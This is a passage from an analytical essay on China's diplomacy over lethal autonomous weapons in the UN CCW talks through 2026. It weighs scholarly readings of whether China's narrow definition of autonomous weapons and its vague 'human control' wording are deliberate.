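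This characterisation is far broader than the five characteristics because it does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, attack indiscriminately or evolve. It therefore covers the missile that searches for one model of tank. China could have blocked the report and did not. This was a real concession on terminology, but China gave up little else, because the group did not attach a ban to the broad category. The group listed measures for complying with existing law, such as limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and providing a means of stopping the weapon where feasible. These measures are close to what China had proposed for acceptable weapons.

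The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had failed to agree on any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles. It wanted a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably. The second ban had wide support in the GGE but was not in the final text. It was also close to China's own concern about machines that evolve beyond human expectations.

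The report gave China an agreed characterisation, one of its two conditions for negotiating, but the scope of regulation was still in dispute. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, counted 163 votes in favour, five against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstentions. China abstained again. Because the resolution placed the negotiations in the CCW, China's preferred forum, the abstention fits better with the view that conditions were still not mature than with reluctance about talks in New York.

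### The Seventh Review Conference

When the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, states had proposed competing mandates. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of negotiation. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the question, had suggested 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028.

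Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold tracked changes to the text through the last night, as supporters of a treaty made concessions. The text first referred to a "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument without that presumption. A later version still included "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase, and it was removed by 3:30 a.m.

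The GGE now has two years, with ten meeting days in each, to prepare an instrument setting out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should put it into practice. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its report to the CCW's 2028 annual meeting must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session opens on 1 March 2027.

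Neither Løvold nor 日本時事新聞 reports a statement by China at the conference. Løvold and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) both blame Russia and the United States for weakening the text. China's view of the mandate therefore has to be inferred from its earlier positions and the fact that it did not block consensus. The mandate keeps the talks in the CCW and postpones the question of a treaty while states argue about scope, which is close to what China had asked for in October 2025. But it contains no commitment to prohibit any weapon, so it falls short of even the narrow ban in China's 2022 paper. A recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 will need China's consent, and China will then have to decide whether the conditions are ripe.

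## Whether the ambiguity is deliberate: analysts' readings and the evidence

China has not explained who would judge whether conditions are ripe for a treaty, or how much control it means by "human control". Elsa Kania suggested in April 2018 that China might be keeping its position unclear on purpose, and several later writers have agreed. The claim is hard to test because it is about intentions. It also tends to blur the difference between a narrow definition and an ambiguous position. The five characteristics in China's definition exclude most weapons, but they do so fairly openly. China's position is ambiguous in the strict sense on points where nobody outside its government can tell what it would accept, such as whether the ban its delegation called for on 13 April 2018 was limited to weapons that met the definition.

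### Kania's argument

Kania asked why China had backed a ban when the United States and Russia had not, although the PLA was just as interested in military AI. She began her answer with the definition, writing that a ban on weapons with such extreme features could be symbolic while "implicitly legitimizing the development" of autonomous weapons that lacked them.

One analyst who considers the ambiguity deliberate also noted that the April 2018 paper dropped China's 2016 support for a binding protocol. This is the weakest step in her argument, because the delegation asked for a protocol only days after submitting that paper. The two changes may reflect poor coordination as easily as design.

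The PLA's terminology is better evidence. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania noted that the diplomats' definition was much more stringent, and warned that there might be "daylight" between China's diplomacy and the military's approach. The two definitions hardly overlap, even allowing for their different purposes (one explains a term to officers, and the other identifies weapons to ban). The 2018 paper's definition covers only weapons that kill regardless of target, so a missile that uses AI to hunt for tanks fits the dictionary's definition but not the diplomats'.

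China's air force announced a swarm contest on the same day that China called for a ban. Kania took this as a sign that diplomacy was unlikely to stop China from building autonomous weapons. That is probably right, but a ban only on using the weapons would not have required China to stop building them.

Kania linked all this to the PLA's doctrine of legal warfare, which treats international law as something to exploit in a conflict. The PLA aims to seize "legal principle superiority" and to use "restriction through law" to delegitimise its opponent. Kania drew two possible motives from the doctrine. China might want to keep its options open while speaking like a supporter of the ban. It might also want to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where the public cares more about such weapons. Peter Singer, a specialist on modern warfare, likewise told TIME in 2019 that China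 was developing the technology while trying to use international law "as a limit against their competitors". Any such pressure would have to be political, because a ban that followed China's definition would leave almost every American weapon lawful.

Kania cited cyber security as a precedent, since China had denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while building its own offensive forces. She also cited contrary evidence from the political scientist Iain Johnston, who had found that China after Mao sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

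Kania also did not expect the PLA to send uncontrolled autonomous weapons into battle. She considered the technology too brittle, and PLA commanders prize central control so much that they hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. The PLA must also keep the Communist Party in power, which gives it another reason to distrust unpredictable machines. Kania thought the PLA would accept a person "on the loop", who supervises a weapon and can step in, instead of one "in the loop", who controls it directly. Her assessment weakens the case for bad faith. If the PLA does not want weapons that nobody can stop, China can sincerely offer to ban them, though it would give up very little by doing so.

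### Chinese delegates and scholars

China's diplomats deny that their definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. The delegates expected rapid technical progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, the definition describes weapons that will exist, and states should ban them before anyone has them, as they did with blinding lasers.

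The delegates had an interest in defending their government's text, but their answer is serious. It explains the criteria of full autonomy and impossibility of termination, but not the criterion of indiscriminate effect. Progress in sensors and software should make weapons better at telling targets apart, so unsupervised American weapons would probably not meet that criterion. A government afraid of those weapons would therefore have good reason to drop it.

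Qiao-Franco and Bode studied what Chinese actors do in four areas (the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy) and concluded that competing practices in these areas pull China's position in different directions. They accepted neither the delegates' view nor a simple story of deception. They agreed with Kania that China's understanding of LAWS is narrow, and connected this with China's wish to keep the weapons separate from uses of AI it considers beneficial. An official who funds image recognition, for example, has reason to keep that technology out of an arms treaty even if a colleague in Geneva wants the treaty to succeed.

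Chinese scholars have been more precise about human control than their government. A working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy wrote in *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) that people should keep the ability to intervene as "intelligent weapons" become more autonomous. On autonomous weapons, the group repeated the government's 2022 paper. It noted that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term, but took it to mean that people confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before a strike. A drone that chose its own target would not meet this definition even if its operator could abort the attack, but the government's 2022 paper might allow it. Chinese experts can evidently define human control, so a lack of expertise does not explain why the government has left the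 term open.

In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) used official, military and academic sources to map the wider domestic debate. They found that Chinese writers actively debate the ethics of military AI, but reject universal standards in favour of ones based on sovereignty and insist that the Party lead human control. They also identified a "strategic use of ambiguity" that balances international cooperation against national security. This supports Kania's reading, and draws on a much broader set of Chinese sources than she used in 2018.

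### Readings of the 2021 paper

Commentators disagreed about China's paper on military AI as soon as it appeared. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed it as "gibberish" that did not mention restricting machines that can choose and fire on targets. That is too harsh, because the Chinese paper's demands on human control and suspension, though vague and non-binding, would restrict such machines if states followed them.

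In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) cited the same passage as support for a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend. They read too much into it, because China did not propose such an agreement in its paper.

Others concentrated on China's image. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, wrote in *Behind Beijing’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that China wanted to present itself as a responsible international player. This is plausible but not specific to China, because most governments that publish such papers want to look responsible. The analyst Megha Pardhi, quoted by The Next Web, agreed about China's image and added that China might be proposing rules because it feared it could not catch up with its rivals.

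If Pardhi's second suggestion is right, China's interest in rules should fade as its technology improves. China's wording did become more cautious, and by 2024 it wanted a treaty only "when conditions are ripe". But the fear of falling behind had not gone away. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a March 2025 policy paper based on Chinese-language scholarship, describes American success in AI as a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists.

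### Deliberate ambiguity

If China is unclear on purpose, it should avoid plain answers even when they would be easy to give, and the gaps in its position should protect weapons it wants. Its record on plain answers is mixed. China asked for a strict definition of the human role in 2016 and confirmed in 2018 that its ban covered use only, but it has left "human control" undefined since 2021. TIME reported from the August 2019 session that Chinese delegates called killer robots a humanitarian concern but intervened to weaken the text. Laura Nolan, a campaigner who watched the session, thought the Chinese delegates were happy to let Russia do the obstructing.

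The gaps do suit China's arms programmes, because China can avoid choosing between a loose and a strict meaning of "human control". In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated Atlas, a swarm system in which a single operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), the developers claimed that the drones could tell targets apart, divide up tasks and strike with precision on their own. One person could hardly assess 96 targets at once, but might be able to recall the whole swarm. Atlas may well be acceptable under China's 2022 proposal if "human control" means the power to recall it. If the term means confirming each target, as the Tsinghua group understood it, the operator would have to approve every strike, and the swarm would lose much of its advantage.

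This fit between the gaps and the weapons is the best evidence for deliberate ambiguity, although a government may benefit from vague wording without having planned it. In the master's thesis *Silver Tongued*, Ellis (2026) tried to establish intent from the texts. She coded 15 documents for foreign audiences and 16 for domestic ones, line by line, and concluded that China tailors its language to the audience as "an intentional hedging strategy". But a difference between the two sets does not show that anyone planned it, because diplomats and officers who never consulted one another would also produce documents that differ.

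### Diplomats and the military

If China's position is unclear because its diplomats and soldiers disagree, their writings should conflict on points that matter, and some do. One issue of *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, covered both the position paper and an article on naval drones from a PLA website. The article called for drones that could act independently if they lost contact with other forces. That conflicts with the diplomats' request that people be able to suspend weapons, unless the drones stop by themselves when the link fails.

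Most of the military writing is closer to the official line. Another article that CNA summarised, from the official newspaper *PLA Daily*, predicted that machines would lead in carrying out operations while people kept planning, final decisions and top-level control. A later issue of CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) described a *PLA Daily* article that treated "in the loop" control as an intermediate stage and predicted that armies would move to "on the loop" supervision. This is compatible with China's 2022 proposal, which does not clearly require people to approve each target.

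No direct evidence of a quarrel has emerged, and the defence ministry's spokesperson repeated the diplomats' demand for human control in March 2026. The push for autonomy also comes from above both institutions. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that Xi Jinping called in October 2022 for China to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". His call came three months after China's diplomats had proposed banning unacceptable autonomous weapons. The PLA was therefore not defying national policy when it developed unmanned, intelligent systems. Weak coordination may explain smaller oddities, such as the missing protocol in the 2018 paper, but it is a poor explanation for a position that has kept its main features for eight years.

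### Concern about future weapons

If China sincerely feared these weapons, it would probably voice that fear outside the arms talks too, limit its own forces and spend some diplomatic effort on a ban. Its leaders do talk about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American group that favours international limits on AI, includes an appeal to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" and that people can press a stop button at critical moments. It also quotes Xi's call at the 2026 World AI Forum for measures "to forestall loss of control". Xi was speaking about AI in general, so his remark shows concern about control but not willingness to give up a particular weapon.

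Bode and colleagues thought that China worried less about robots escaping human control than about American power. Chinese analysts had watched the United States defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and later use drones across the Middle East, and they saw it as the leader in applying AI and robotics to war. On this reading, a ban could restrain China's adversaries. The delegates' remark about advanced countries such as the United States fits this account, and China's concern about American weapons could be as sincere as a concern about losing control of machines.

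There is less evidence that China has pushed for a binding instrument or restrained its own weapons development. The same researchers attended GGE meetings and saw no clear urgency among the Chinese delegates to obtain such an instrument. They found no public Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons. They also listed Chinese loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area before attacking) that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) describes the drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous jets that China showed at its September 2025 parade as core components of its future force.

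But building autonomous weapons does not prove that China's concern is insincere. Almost none of these systems would meet the five characteristics. In 1995, China also backed a strong protocol on blinding lasers although a Chinese company was already selling such a laser. In his Lieber Institute study, Gerald Mako found that China's exported armed drones still work mainly as remotely piloted aircraft, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. He also found that China publishes no detailed procedures for reviewing the legality of new weapons. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether the PLA holds its designs to the standard of control that China's diplomats describe.

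### Bargaining by a major power

China has acted as a major power would if it were simply bargaining. It offered to ban weapons that the PLA has little reason to order, but resisted limits on those it is building. It also opposed a treaty that would not bind its rivals among the "major players", and kept to the CCW, where it has a veto. It accepted a much broader characterisation of LAWS in September 2026, when no ban was attached to it. In his earlier study for the Lieber Institute, Mako called the stance "undeniably comfortable", with little risk for China.

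This explanation needs the fewest assumptions about hidden motives and accounts for most of the record, but it fits almost any behaviour. It would be seriously weakened only if China accepted a limit that put it at a disadvantage, on a weapon that it was already fielding and its rivals were not. It also does not exclude the other explanations, since a government can bargain over a danger that it really fears, and vague wording is a common bargaining tool. The evidence supports a modest version of Kania's claim: China has probably left "human control" undefined on purpose, because it could have defined the term and gains from not doing so. The narrow definition is better described as a negotiating position than as an ambiguity.

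Other powers bargain in much the same way. Britain and France also started with strict definitions. In 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Britain described an autonomous system as one that can understand "a high level of intent" and act on it without much human oversight, a definition that excludes most existing machines.

American diplomats have called their standard, appropriate human judgment, "a flexible term". Bode and colleagues interpreted the standard as an effort to shape the debate without binding American weapons programmes. Russia cites experience with existing autonomous systems as proof of the benefits of autonomy, but wants to exclude those systems from the talks. Bareis and Bächle compared Chinese and American military policy in *"Autonomous Weapons" as a Geopolitical Signifier in a National Power Play* (2022). They found that both countries mix the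 language of legal restraint with displays of national dominance, sometimes deliberately creating confusion.

China has named a class of autonomous weapons that it would prohibit by treaty, which neither the United States nor Russia has done. The United States, however, published a directive in 2012 that requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and sets up a review process for autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban such weapons, but outsiders can judge American practice against it. China has published nothing comparable for the PLA.
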